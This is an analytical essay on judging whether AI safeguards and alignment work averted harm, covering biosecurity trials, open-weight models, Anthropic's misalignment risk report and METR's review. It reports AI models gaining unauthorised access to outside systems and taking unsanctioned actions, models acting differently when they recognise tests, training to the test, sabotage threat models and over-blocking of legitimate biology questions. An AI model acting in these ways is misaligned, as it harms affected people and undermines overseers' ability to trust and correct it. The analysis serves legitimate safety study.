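This standard is demanding, and a model could give some help in biology without meeting it. Gupta and colleagues also list an Anthropic trial in which Opus 4 raised participants' scores by a factor of 2.53. That result contributed to the ASL-3 decision, although Zhang and colleagues note that earlier trials of this kind had as few as 8 to 10 participants.

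The trials' results are consistent with each other if mid-2025 models were very good at supplying knowledge but much worse at supplying the skill to use it. A novice who correctly answers a question about an experiment may still ruin the experiment. This gap may shrink, because models are improving and people are still learning to use them. Zhang and colleagues found that the models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give.

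In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information that could be misused, even though the models' ordinary safeguards were on. So e, the worked example's term for the share of disasters that prevention stops, was probably low for these models, at least for questions like those in the tests. Developers have since added much stronger filters.

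### Open-weight models as a comparator

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can download and run the model. Those developers then cannot monitor how the model is used or stop users from removing its filters. If safeguards on closed models are the only thing preventing AI-assisted attacks, we would expect attackers to be turning to open-weight models.

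Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the company's model, Beam, with 12 other open-weight models. All 13 scored between 48% and 61% on a test of practical laboratory knowledge, where 31% was enough to beat the median expert answering questions in their own field. On a set of 398 high-risk biological requests, ten of the models each refused at most 36%, while Beam refused 65% and the other two refused 61% and 77%.

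No publicly known biological attack has been traced to help from an open-weight model, even though people refused by closed models could turn to one. This is only weak evidence that the safeguards on closed models have averted nothing, because open-weight models, like Italy before 2000, are a comparison group that had some of the same protections. Their developers train them to refuse some requests, and attackers who use them still face police surveillance and suppliers who screen orders for dangerous DNA.

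The comparison is also weak evidence about the most capable models, because open-weight models lag behind them. If Anthropic is right that Fable 5 offers help unavailable anywhere else, nobody has yet seen what happens when everyone has that help. Once an open-weight model catches up, a filter on Fable 5 will no longer keep the knowledge from anyone determined to get it, just as OpenAI's delay stopped mattering when the Brown replica appeared. Such filters delay access, so they earn credit for averting a disaster only if somebody uses the time to strengthen other defences, or if the attacker would have given up.

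Few people want to carry out such an attack, and fewer have the skill, money and patience, so a quiet year would be likely even if the danger had grown considerably. If unprotected models raised the rate of catastrophic attacks from one a century to one every 20 years, the chance of a quiet year would fall only from 99% to 95%. It would take about 27 quiet years for the record to favour the lower rate by three to one. An attack might also take years to prepare, in which case the first quiet years would be even less informative.

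Reflection AI's own trial shows why rare attackers are hard to study. Ten novices used Beam to write a plan and ten used Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero, but one Kimi user scored 56, 85% of that group's total. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot support Reflection AI's conclusion that neither model gives novices material help. A median of zero is also not very reassuring when the danger comes from the most successful person in a group. With one high score among ten people, the 95% confidence interval for the share of such users who would do as well runs from 0.3% to 45%.

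Reflection justified releasing Beam by its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond that of comparable open-weight models already available, such as Kimi K3. This baseline is sensible for a single release, since people could still use Kimi K3 if Beam were withheld, but it works badly as a rule for every release. If each new model is 5% more capable than the last, each developer can call its own contribution immaterial, yet ten releases later attackers have a model 63% more capable than the first.

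### A gap in the filters and five banned users

Anthropic accidentally created another case for comparison. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company's biological filters did not run on its contractors' traffic from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had 133 million exchanges with the models in that time. Anthropic found no evidence of misuse but warned that similar gaps might exist elsewhere.

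The rule of three, also used for the years without nuclear war, gives an upper bound of 6 in 100,000 when there is no misuse among 50,000 people. At that rate, 100 million users could include as many as 6,000 people with bad intentions. The rate is also probably lower among contractors than among the public, since contractors work under their own names and are paid to do something else. The episode shows that filters rarely have anything to stop, but not how much harm they would prevent when they do.

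Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, allow a deliberate version of this comparison. According to Anthropic's September 2026 system card, Fable 5.1 has extra biology safeguards and Mythos 5.1 is the same model without them. Laboratory tests of the two can show how much the safeguards block. Their real-world records will be harder to compare, because Anthropic offers Mythos models to life scientists through a verification programme, and verified users are not typical users.

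Actual attempts at misuse would be the closest equivalent to the precursors that reactor analysts count. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* describes five cases from 2026 in which Anthropic banned researchers whose work might have contributed to a weapon. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that in one case, a scientist was planning work at a military research institute that would have made a virus more harmful. Such research can also lead to vaccines, and Anthropic does not know whether anyone meant to use it for a weapon.

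A ban averted an attack only if the person intended one, would have succeeded with Claude's help, and could not have succeeded with another model or without one. Each condition is doubtful in these cases. The banned users were trained researchers, while the trials mostly tested novices, so even a perfect trial of novices would not have measured how much Claude might have helped them. Anthropic says none of the banned users used its Fable or Mythos models, so the cases do not test the safeguards on its most capable systems.

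### The sceptics' case and the developers' case

Sceptics can point to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, which concludes that controlled studies found limited evidence that general-purpose models added much to what people could already do with the internet. An earlier trial by the research institute RAND, which used models from 2023, also found no significant difference between the plans of teams with and without AI. Even Anthropic told The New York Times that, in its 2025 evaluations, its older models could not yet meaningfully assist dangerous research. For those models, the best explanation of why nothing happened is that the threat was not yet real, or was so small that other obstacles would have stopped an attack anyway, so the ASL-3 safeguards probably averted nothing in their first year.

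Developers can answer that they never claimed otherwise. They acted because they could not rule out the danger, and the capabilities they worried about arrived soon afterwards. Their best evidence is the fourfold improvement that Zhang and colleagues measured and how quickly models have improved since. The sceptics' best trial tested models that were more than a year old by the time Anthropic launched Fable 5, and Hong and colleagues themselves warn against using it to estimate the worst case. A company that waited for a laboratory trial of each new model would get the results after the model was in use.

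The developers' strongest claim, that Fable 5 gives significant uplift, is the weak point in their case because it comes from Anthropic's own assessments. A company has some interest in describing its product as dangerously powerful, but it has a much stronger interest in not turning customers away, and Anthropic blocked almost every biology question its customers asked. The company therefore probably believes its assessment, but this doesn't make the assessment likely to be right. A randomised trial of Fable 5 with its filters off would be far better evidence.

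For now, credit for the safeguards has to rest on the number of deaths they are expected to prevent. Suppose that unprotected models would add a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 of an attack that kills a million people, and that safeguards would stop half of those attacks. They would then save an average of 50 lives a year. If the chance were 1 in 1,000, they would save 500. But blocking biology questions also leads to deaths because it slows medical research, and a one-year delay to a good treatment can easily cause more than 50. Anthropic's narrower filters of August 2026 reduced this harm for patients, students and doctors, but most of the medical benefit would come from the drug developers whose questions Fable 5 still blocked.

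## AI misalignment: safeguards or limited capability?

An AI model is misaligned when it acts on aims that its developers and users did not intend. Such a model could do harm even if nobody misused it. Models are still becoming more capable, but people already disagree about why no misaligned model has caused a catastrophe so far.

The most direct attempt to answer the question is a review of Anthropic's own risk assessment. In August 2026, the company rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" for the models it had on July 15. METR, an independent organisation that assesses AI systems, reviewed that claim two months later. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the rating as a best guess. But they thought the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities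 were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or its alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as intended. If they are right, the lack of catastrophes so far mostly counts as "spared for other reasons", and some of the harm may only have been postponed.

### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is about models that do real work inside an organisation. Such a model could use its access to tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions, for example by altering safety research results, and so make a later disaster more likely. For each of three kinds of misalignment, Anthropic estimates how much danger there would be without safeguards and whether the safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

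| Kind of misalignment | Danger before safeguards | Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Already known | Present, but expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown and severe, in certain contexts only | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown and severe, in most contexts | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |

Misalignment that is severe in most contexts would be the hardest kind to contain, so Anthropic relies mainly on its belief that the models don't have it. Earlier models trained in similar ways did not show it. Models that researchers deliberately trained to be misaligned behaved badly in obvious ways. Anthropic also thinks its own training was unlikely to produce this kind of misalignment, and its assessment of the finished models found no sign of it.

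Much of this evidence consists of assessments that found no misalignment, which is reassuring only to the extent that they would have detected it. Suppose a model had a 10% chance of being severely misaligned before it was assessed. A clean result lowers that chance to 0.6% if the assessment would have caught the problem 95% of the time, but only to 7% if it would have caught it 30% of the time.

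Anthropic therefore starts from a different claim, that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine oversight on purpose. This claim is about limited capability, and even the part of Anthropic's case that seems to credit alignment training depends on what the models cannot yet do.

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk from the company's models of summer 2025 as "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic raised its rating from "very low" to "low" in August 2026 because of recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

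### METR's review

Jurkovic and colleagues called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it, although the reviewers say that it redacted nothing and that none of their conclusions changed. The reviewers' criticisms are easier to trust than their agreement, because the power to veto a review is more likely to soften criticism than to produce it.

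The reason for a low risk matters because it determines what happens next. Let a be the chance that a model attempts something severe, c the chance that the attempt would lead to catastrophe if nobody stopped it, and m the chance that the safeguards miss it. Then

risk = a × c × m

The table uses invented figures for two developers with the same risk today.

| Why the risk is low | a | c | m | Risk today | Risk if c rises to 50% |
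|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited capability | 50% | 0.1% | 50% | 0.025% | 12.5% |
| Training and safeguards | 1% | 50% | 5% | 0.025% | 0.025% |

Both developers could truthfully report the same low risk, and both would probably have a year without a catastrophe. But for the first, the next generation of models could raise the risk 500-fold even if training and safeguards stayed the same. METR's reading puts Anthropic closer to the first developer.

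There is evidence that the protection from limited capability is running out. METR had much more access to Anthropic's data for its next review, which was about the danger of AI models automating research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but said that they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had set the threshold at a doubling of the pace of AI progress and believed that its models had not reached it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Two weeks after METR's review, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. A developer that relies on its models'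 limits for safety may therefore not notice when those limits are gone.

In March 2026, when METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it counted the model's weeks of use without a major incident as evidence of low risk (METR, 2026). In May, METR (2026) found Anthropic's evidence on automated research inadequate but still accepted a "very low" rating, partly because nobody had publicly reported that the model could automate a key field.

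This is reasonable evidence about capability, because many users have an incentive to find out what a new model can do and to talk about it. It is much weaker evidence about rare behaviour, because a model that would cause a disaster once in ten years on average has a 99% chance of getting through its first six weeks without one.

### Training the same model twice

Developers can test alignment training by comparison, as they can with misuse filters. They train one copy of a model with an intervention and another without it, then give both the same test. The second copy is an almost ideal control because it starts out identical to the first and nothing the first learns can affect it.

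Kutasov and colleagues ran experiments of this kind on older Claude models in *Teaching Claude Why*, which Anthropic published in May 2026. They measured how often a model misbehaved in fictional dilemmas. When they trained the model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour on the test fell to about zero, even though the training was about other people's choices. Training models on stories about AIs behaving well, or on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, also helped.

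In another condition, the researchers trained a model directly on cases like those in the test. Its test score improved, but it did no better on separate audits. Someone who saw only the test results would have credited this training with making the model safer, when it had mostly taught the model to handle that kind of test.

In a December 2026 piece on the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, Jack Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The results of Kutasov and colleagues fit this, since their direct training generalized poorly and their advice training was an exception. Lindsey was giving a judgement rather than reporting an experiment, but Anthropic's employees have little reason to understate how well its training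 works. Until someone repeats the comparison on newer models, it would be unwise to assume that advice training works equally well on them.

### From test scores to catastrophes

Even a method that generalises well has only been shown to reduce misbehaviour, which is several steps short of showing that it lowers the chance of catastrophe. One problem is that a model that never misbehaves in testing may still do so in use. If a model misbehaves in none of 1,000 trials, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3% on its failure rate, which would allow up to 3,000 failures in a million similar situations. These failures would also be correlated, because every copy of a model has the same weights, so a situation that brings out a flaw in one copy will tend to bring it out in all of them.

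The situations may not be similar either, because models can sometimes tell when they are being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of the situations it treats as real and in none of those it treats as tests. If it recognises nine tests out of ten, researchers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 2%. If further training makes it recognise every test, the measured rate will fall to zero, but its behaviour in real use will not change. METR (2026) raised this as a weakness of the alignment assessment of Opus 4.6, and Anthropic lists it as a limitation of its August report.

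Anthropic also acknowledges that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger. Experiments on today's models cannot rule this out. Similarly, in the ozone simulation, measurements of the tropical lower stratosphere showed no sign of the collapse for nearly eighty years before it happened.

The experiments are good evidence that alignment training reduced some kinds of misbehaviour in the models tested. The case that it averted a catastrophe is weak, because if METR is right, models up to July 2026 probably could not have caused one.

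### The OpenAI pause as a possible precursor

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, reports that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

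The incident may have been the kind of precursor that reactor analysts count, since one barrier failed and no catastrophe followed. To score it, an analyst would need to know what the model did with its access, what else it could have reached, which barriers remained and how often each fails. The analyst would also need to check whether a single fault could have disabled several barriers, and estimate the chance that a model of that ability could have caused a catastrophe if every barrier had failed.

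Without operating records like the NRC's, most of these numbers would be guesses. If an analyst multiplied three guesses that could each be ten times too high or too low, the result could be a thousand times too high or too low. The 35-second figure is precise, but it covers only the time after somebody gives the shutdown order. If people took an hour to notice the problem, the shutdown itself would account for about 1% of the delay.

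The pause came after the model had gained access, so it could have prevented a repeat while OpenAI made its changes, but not the original incident. OpenAI deserves some credit ex ante for accepting the delay, but how much depends on how likely a repeat was and how bad it could have been.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

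The rate of four cases in 481 million is very low, probably in part because most of those transcripts gave the model no opportunity to do anything similar. In another security test, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access. The model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of the 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That is 21%, with a 95% interval of roughly 11% to 35%. Neither rate applies to ordinary use, because in both cases the testers had switched off the safeguards that limit what released models will do in cybersecurity. The two rates also measure different things. A useful precursor rate would need a consistent definition of an incident and a count of the occasions on which one could have happened.

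Accounts also differ on what these incidents are precursors of. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that they were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration rather than as evidence of misaligned goals. It later walked back that position, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Correcting the misconfiguration would remove the danger if it were the whole explanation, but if the alignment problems contributed, a different security mistake could lead to similar harm.

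Reactor owners have to report serious faults to the NRC, which makes it possible to count nuclear precursors. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, asks for stricter reporting of incidents and near misses at AI companies. Benton thinks Anthropic has been partly lucky not to have an incident as severe as one in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Without near-miss records from all the companies, it is hard to tell whether one of them has been careful or lucky.

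### Whether human feedback would have come anyway

Some alignment work also makes money, because customers want models that follow instructions. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's outputs and training steers the model towards the kind they prefer. Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version in 2017, partly in the hope of making advanced AI safer.

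Critics later argued that RLHF had mainly made AI more profitable and so brought dangerous models closer. In a 2023 post, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano argued that the method had not yet had much effect on companies' income, since training on examples of good answers worked nearly as well. He added that the more valuable RLHF became, the more certain it was that somebody would have developed it anyway. Critics replying to the post pointed to ChatGPT, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF and released two months earlier, and to the rush of investment that followed.

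If RLHF would have been developed anyway, its developers deserve little blame for speeding up AI and little credit for making models better behaved. In that case, their effect was to make RLHF available sooner. Christiano valued that head start because other safety research could build on it, including research on the harder problem of training models whose work people cannot easily judge.

There is good evidence that somebody else would have developed RLHF. By 2009 Bradley Knox and Peter Stone had trained a program to play Tetris using a person's approval and disapproval. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained with human feedback to those of GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times as large. No AI company would have ignored an improvement like that for long. The safety researchers were like the first catcher in Collins's window example, with several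 others behind them who all expected to profit from making the catch. The researchers probably brought RLHF forward by a few years at most.

Test scores can similarly mislead people about what deserves credit. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) found that scores on many safety benchmarks correlate closely with a model's general capability. Those scores would have improved as models became more capable, even if nobody had worked on safety.

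If a safety measure costs a company money, it is less likely that the company would have adopted it anyway. Mowshowitz reports that in October 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, by listing measures that had been commercially costly. They included Anthropic's strict biology safeguards and its support for SB 53, California's AI safety law. Amodei also argued that a company at the frontier can raise standards across the industry.

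Calvin's own list included Anthropic's $500 billion of computing deals and its heavy spending on speeding up AI research. Amodei called these ordinary business. They still belong in the calculation because the right baseline is a world without Anthropic, which would have neither its safeguards nor the pressure it puts on its rivals. According to Benton, many safety researchers at AI companies believe that less conscientious people would replace them if they stopped. That may be true of each company separately, but the reasoning works badly if all of them follow it, as does Reflection AI's case for releasing Beam.

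### The comparison with Y2K

Some people who worry about AI cite Y2K as a success to repeat, in which experts warned of a disaster, organisations did the work to prevent it, and it did not happen. That account is fair for critical systems but gives the repairs too much credit for most others. Y2K was also an unusually easy problem to prevent.

Unlike the Y2K bug, which had a date everybody knew, misalignment has no deadline. If METR's suspicion is right, Anthropic's models passed an early-warning threshold without the company recognising it. There will also be no equivalent of January 2000, when people could see that the moment of greatest danger was over.

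Anyone could test a computer for the Y2K fault by setting its clock forward, but AI developers have no similar way to test a model with the abilities its successors will have. The closest they can come is to train a model to be misaligned on purpose and see whether their usual assessment catches it, as Anthropic has done. This is a useful check on the assessment, but misalignment that arises by accident may look different from misalignment that researchers create. A model may also behave better when it recognises that it is being tested, which was not a problem in testing for the Y2K fault.

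Most organisations that paid for Y2K repairs would have suffered from the failures themselves. A bank that did nothing, for example, risked disrupting its own payments. A misaligned model could harm people everywhere, but its developer alone would pay to prevent this and might fall behind competitors. Benton argues that competition therefore pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety. The comparison with Y2K works best for faults that annoy customers, such as a model ignoring instructions, which developers would have fixed anyway.

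The dangerous cases are more like PathLAN, the hospital system that produced wrong but plausible risk scores for months before a health visitor noticed. A model that altered the results of safety research would cause the same kind of error, and the people relying on those results might have no one like the health visitor to notice it.

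## Rewarding prevention when the outcome cannot be scored

People usually have to decide which preventive work to reward long before anyone can tell whether it averted anything. Voters do this when they re-elect a government, managers when they promote staff, and funders when they choose between research grants. Election studies and laboratory experiments suggest that most of these people judge by what happened, which is a poor guide to what prevention achieved.

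### What voters reward

The best-known evidence comes from American presidential elections. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) matched votes in 3,141 counties from 1988 to 2004 with federal spending on disasters. It separated relief, which the government pays after a disaster, from preparedness, such as flood protection and earthquake planning. It also controlled for permanent differences between counties and for anything that affected the whole country in a given year.

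Raising relief in a county from $1 to $10 a person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points for the president's party, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes, but Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar of it prevented about $7 of damage in one four-year election cycle and $15 in the long run. The 95% interval around the $15 runs from about $3 to $27, so preparedness appears to save more than it costs even at the low end. Yet from 1985 to 2004 the government spent about sixteen times as much on relief as on preparedness.

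This result does not clearly show that voters ignore prevention because they cannot see what it prevents, though people often cite it as proof. When Healy and Malhotra divided relief by type, only direct payments to individuals won votes. Relief for shared purposes, such as clearing debris, won none, although it also arrives after a disaster and everybody can see it. Only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals, so the data provide little evidence on whether voters would reward prevention spending paid directly to them.

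Preparedness budgets were also so small that the study could have missed a worthwhile reward in votes. Healy and Malhotra show that a 1% rise in relief spending wins more votes than a 1% rise in preparedness spending, but the preparedness rise costs a sixteenth as much. Relief works out at $27,000 a vote, and the same calculation for preparedness gives a 95% interval that includes about $11,500 a vote. The best estimate of preparedness spending's effect on votes is slightly below zero, so there is no sign of a reward, but the data don't establish that a dollar of preparedness earns fewer votes than a dollar of relief.

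Later research on other countries supports the finding about relief. After the Elbe flooded eastern Germany in August 2002, the governing party gained about seven percentage points in the flooded areas at that year's election, and about a quarter of the gain lasted until the next one. In India, voters punish governing parties for bad monsoons, but less where the government provides relief.

Whether voters are being foolish is a separate question. *Learning about Voter Rationality* analyses in theory what election results can reveal about it. A sensible voter might ignore a preparedness budget because, until a flood shows whether a levee works, it is hard to tell a necessary levee from a favour to a contractor.

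A disaster can make voters care about prevention, but perhaps not for long. In late 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina, 30% of New Orleans residents put repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters named flood protection as their top concern. Some of the drop is because people could name two priorities in the first survey and only one in the second, but probably not most of it.

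Politicians seem to have noticed that voters don't reward spending on prevention. Marginal Revolution links this American finding to Britain's COVID-19 inquiry, which concluded that the government had planned to deal with the impact of a pandemic instead of preventing its spread. Votes may not explain that choice, since British planners had mainly expected influenza, which is very hard to stop. Healy and Malhotra mention an exception to the neglect of prevention. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the American government spent heavily on airport security, which every passenger can see.

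### Judging a decision by its result

Experiments can show more directly whether people confuse a good outcome with a good decision. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students 15 descriptions of medical decisions, most in pairs that differed only in the outcome. In one pair, a physician decides to operate on a man with heart disease. The operation would raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but it kills 8% of patients. The students knew these odds, so they could learn nothing more from the result about whether the decision was wise.

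Participants rated each decision from −3 (inexcusably wrong) to 3 (clearly right). The physician's decision averaged 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the pairs of cases, a successful outcome raised the average rating by 0.70.

Each student saw both versions, and many remembered and repeated their earlier answer, which probably reduced the effect. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people who each saw only one version, and found a larger effect. By their figures, about 71% to 78% of the time, someone who read that the operation succeeded would give a higher rating than someone who read that it failed. Even people who said that the outcome should not count let it affect their ratings.

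After a quiet year, outcome bias gives no advantage to the manager who raised the safety budget, because the manager who cut it had the same good outcome and saved money. Baron and Hershey also found, in experiments with gambles, that people thought better of a choice if the rejected option turned out badly. In prevention, the rejected option is often to do nothing, and nobody sees how that would have turned out.

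Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes are fair evidence when the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. A board that understands nothing about reactors should think less of its managers after a meltdown. But a single year without a meltdown should barely raise its opinion of them, because most careless managers would also get through a year without one.

Judging managers by results can fill an organisation with people who have been lucky. If managers each ran a 5% yearly risk of disaster, about 60% of them would still have clean records after ten years. In *Bold or reckless?*, respondents read about pairs of employees and estimated a 79% chance that a successful risk-taker would be promoted over a cautious colleague. These are people's expectations, and firms may act differently.

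People tend to judge near misses in the same way. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA staff and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions ended in success, failure, or a near miss, where luck helped prevent failure. Participants rated the manager with the near miss about as highly as the successful one, and both ratings differed significantly from that of the manager who failed. In further experiments, people who had information about earlier near misses chose a riskier option than those without it.

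Dillon and Tinsley found that the risk felt smaller to people after a near miss, even if they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. People may therefore not have been making the sensible inference that surviving many near misses is some evidence that each one is not very dangerous. *People calibrate future expectations to past performance when predicting transparently random events* reports that people who had happened to guess coin tosses correctly made riskier bets on the next tosses, although there was nothing to learn from the earlier ones. Expertise doesn't seem to be much protection, since Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* reports that even specialists in risk analysis chose less insurance after a near miss.

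### Why institutions can spend too much

Quiggin argues that Y2K gave people inside organisations an incentive to do too much prevention. Anyone who proposed waiting and fixing faults as they appeared would get little thanks for the savings and a lot of blame for any failure, while proposing to check everything was safe because an uneventful January could be attributed to the checking. If he is right, paying more for prevention is not always the remedy.

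Suppose a $10 million repair would remove a 5% chance of a failure costing $50 million. The repair saves $2.5 million on average, so the firm should not buy it. But suppose the manager who turns it down gets a $5,000 bonus if the system doesn't fail and loses $500,000 in future earnings if it does. Turning it down costs the manager about $20,000 on average, so the manager approves the repair and the firm loses $7.5 million on average.

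Quiggin describes justified scepticism as a public good, because everyone would have saved money if more people had questioned the spending, but each sceptic would have borne the risk of being wrong. The threat of lawsuits added to that risk, since juries have little sympathy for a company that knowingly ignored a small risk. Quiggin thinks litigation helps to explain why the alarm was greatest in English-speaking countries, where people sue more readily. It cannot be the whole explanation, because Sweden spent more per telephone line in 1999 than the United States did.

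Quiggin proposes evaluating programmes afterwards and giving someone the job of questioning them. The Australian government's report on a programme estimated to cost A$12 billion ran to 17 pages and did not compare costs with benefits. Quiggin's model for the questioner is the Catholic Church's "devil's advocate", who argued against proposed saints. Pope John Paul II abolished the office in 1983 and went on to create more saints than all his predecessors since the 16th century combined. This is weak evidence that the office had worked, because a pope who wanted more saints had good reason to abolish it. Quiggin expects such measures to reduce overspending but not eliminate it.

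The same AI company may have both problems, spending too little on preventing harm that would fall mostly on outsiders and too much on visible precautions that would look good in court.

### Why paying for quiet years fails

Suppose a disaster has a 10% chance of happening each year, and project A cuts that chance to 5%. Project B guards against a disaster that cannot happen. A funder that pays each project $1 million for every year without its disaster will pay A $950,000 a year on average and B the full $1 million. B is also cheaper to run, because it earns the same amount whether or not its staff do any work.

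Fining projects for disasters makes this worse, because only A can have one. Any rule that depends only on the outcome and pays more when no disaster happens must, on average, pay B more than A.

Waiting for the record to reveal the difference takes far too long. Each quiet year is 1/0.95 times as likely if the yearly risk is zero as it is if the risk is 5%. For n quiet years to favour zero by 20 to 1,

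(1/0.95)ⁿ = 20, so n ≈ 58

A project with A's remaining risk has only about a 5% chance of going that long without a disaster. On average, its first disaster would come after 20 years. The disaster would prove that the threat had been real, but many people would take it as proof that A had failed, even though A had halved the risk.

### Other ways to pay for AI safety work

Funders can pay for something other than the absence of a catastrophe. The table shows how projects A and B would do under different payment rules, and how a dishonest applicant could exploit each rule.

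| What earns the money | Project A | Project B | How to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet years | 95% of the maximum | 100% | Guard against something impossible |
| Expected risk reduction, judged beforehand | 5 percentage points a year | Nothing, if the judges are right | Exaggerate the danger |
| Measured effect in a controlled test | Whatever part of the effect the test captures | Nothing | Train for the test |
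| Precursors found and reported | A payment for each real fault | Nothing | Split faults up, or create them |
| The verdict of a later panel | Full credit, if the evidence has improved | Nothing, if the evidence has improved | Tell a good story |
| Lower damages or insurance premiums | Half the expected damages | Nothing | Take risks too large to pay for |

The most direct rule is to pay a project for the risk it is expected to remove. If the disaster would cost $10 billion, A is worth $500 million a year and B is worth nothing. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work since renamed Coefficient Giving, described a version of this as "hits-based giving". It was willing to back projects that would probably fail, provided the possible gains were large enough. Criminal justice agencies also try to judge decisions by what was known when they were made. *Trust the process not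 the product* (2019), from the Colorado Division of Probation Services, advises supervisors to do this when reviewing a case.

This rule's weakness is that the money depends on an estimate, often the applicant's own. If the applicant puts the yearly risk at 10% and a sceptic puts it at 0.1%, halving the risk is worth a hundred times as much by the applicant's estimate. A funder can have someone else set the baseline, use the same baseline for every applicant working on the same danger, and pay a reviewer to challenge it. None of this helps much if all the qualified judges work in the field and benefit when people take the danger seriously.

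Judges may also prefer the wrong projects even if everyone is honest. In *Prospective Outcome Bias*, Lewis and Simmons (2019) found that people are more motivated to improve their chances of success when those chances are already high. Cutting a risk from 10% to 5% might therefore appeal to a funder more than cutting it from 90% to 85%, although both cuts prevent the same number of disasters on average. Someone who believes an AI catastrophe is likely should watch for this bias, because a project that leaves the risk at 85% looks like a failure before it starts.

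Paying for effects measured in controlled tests relies less on judgement, and AI developers can run such tests by training matching models with and without an intervention. But researchers will then work on whatever the test measures. In one case, training a model directly on fictional dilemmas improved its test score but not its results on separate audits. Funders also have to allow for luck. If twenty useless methods each have a 5% chance of passing a test, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Requiring each method to pass a second test that the researchers have not seen would remove nearly all of these false successes. Funders who pay only for measured effects would still pay nothing for work on dangers that no test can yet reproduce.

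Paying people to find precursors corrects the tendency to treat a near miss as a success. AI companies already do this for weaknesses in their filters. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to bypass new filters meant to block questions about chemical weapons, and paid four successful participants a total of $55,000. Such bounties are cheap, and the company can check each claim by repeating the attack. Payment should rise with severity, since a flat fee encourages people to report one fault as several smaller ones.

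Bounties work less well for a company's own staff, who could create the faults they report. Aviation offers a better model for them. American pilots can usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation if they report it within ten days to a system run by NASA. Under either arrangement, nobody should earn a bonus for a low number of recorded precursors, because the easiest way to lower that number is to stop looking for them.

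Retrospective panels can use evidence that nobody had at the time. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1995, 21 years after they warned about CFCs. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk and funds research, gave $50,000 to the family of Vasily Arkhipov in 2017 and the same amount to the family of Stanislav Petrov in 2018. Both men had died, so the money could not influence them, though it might encourage others.

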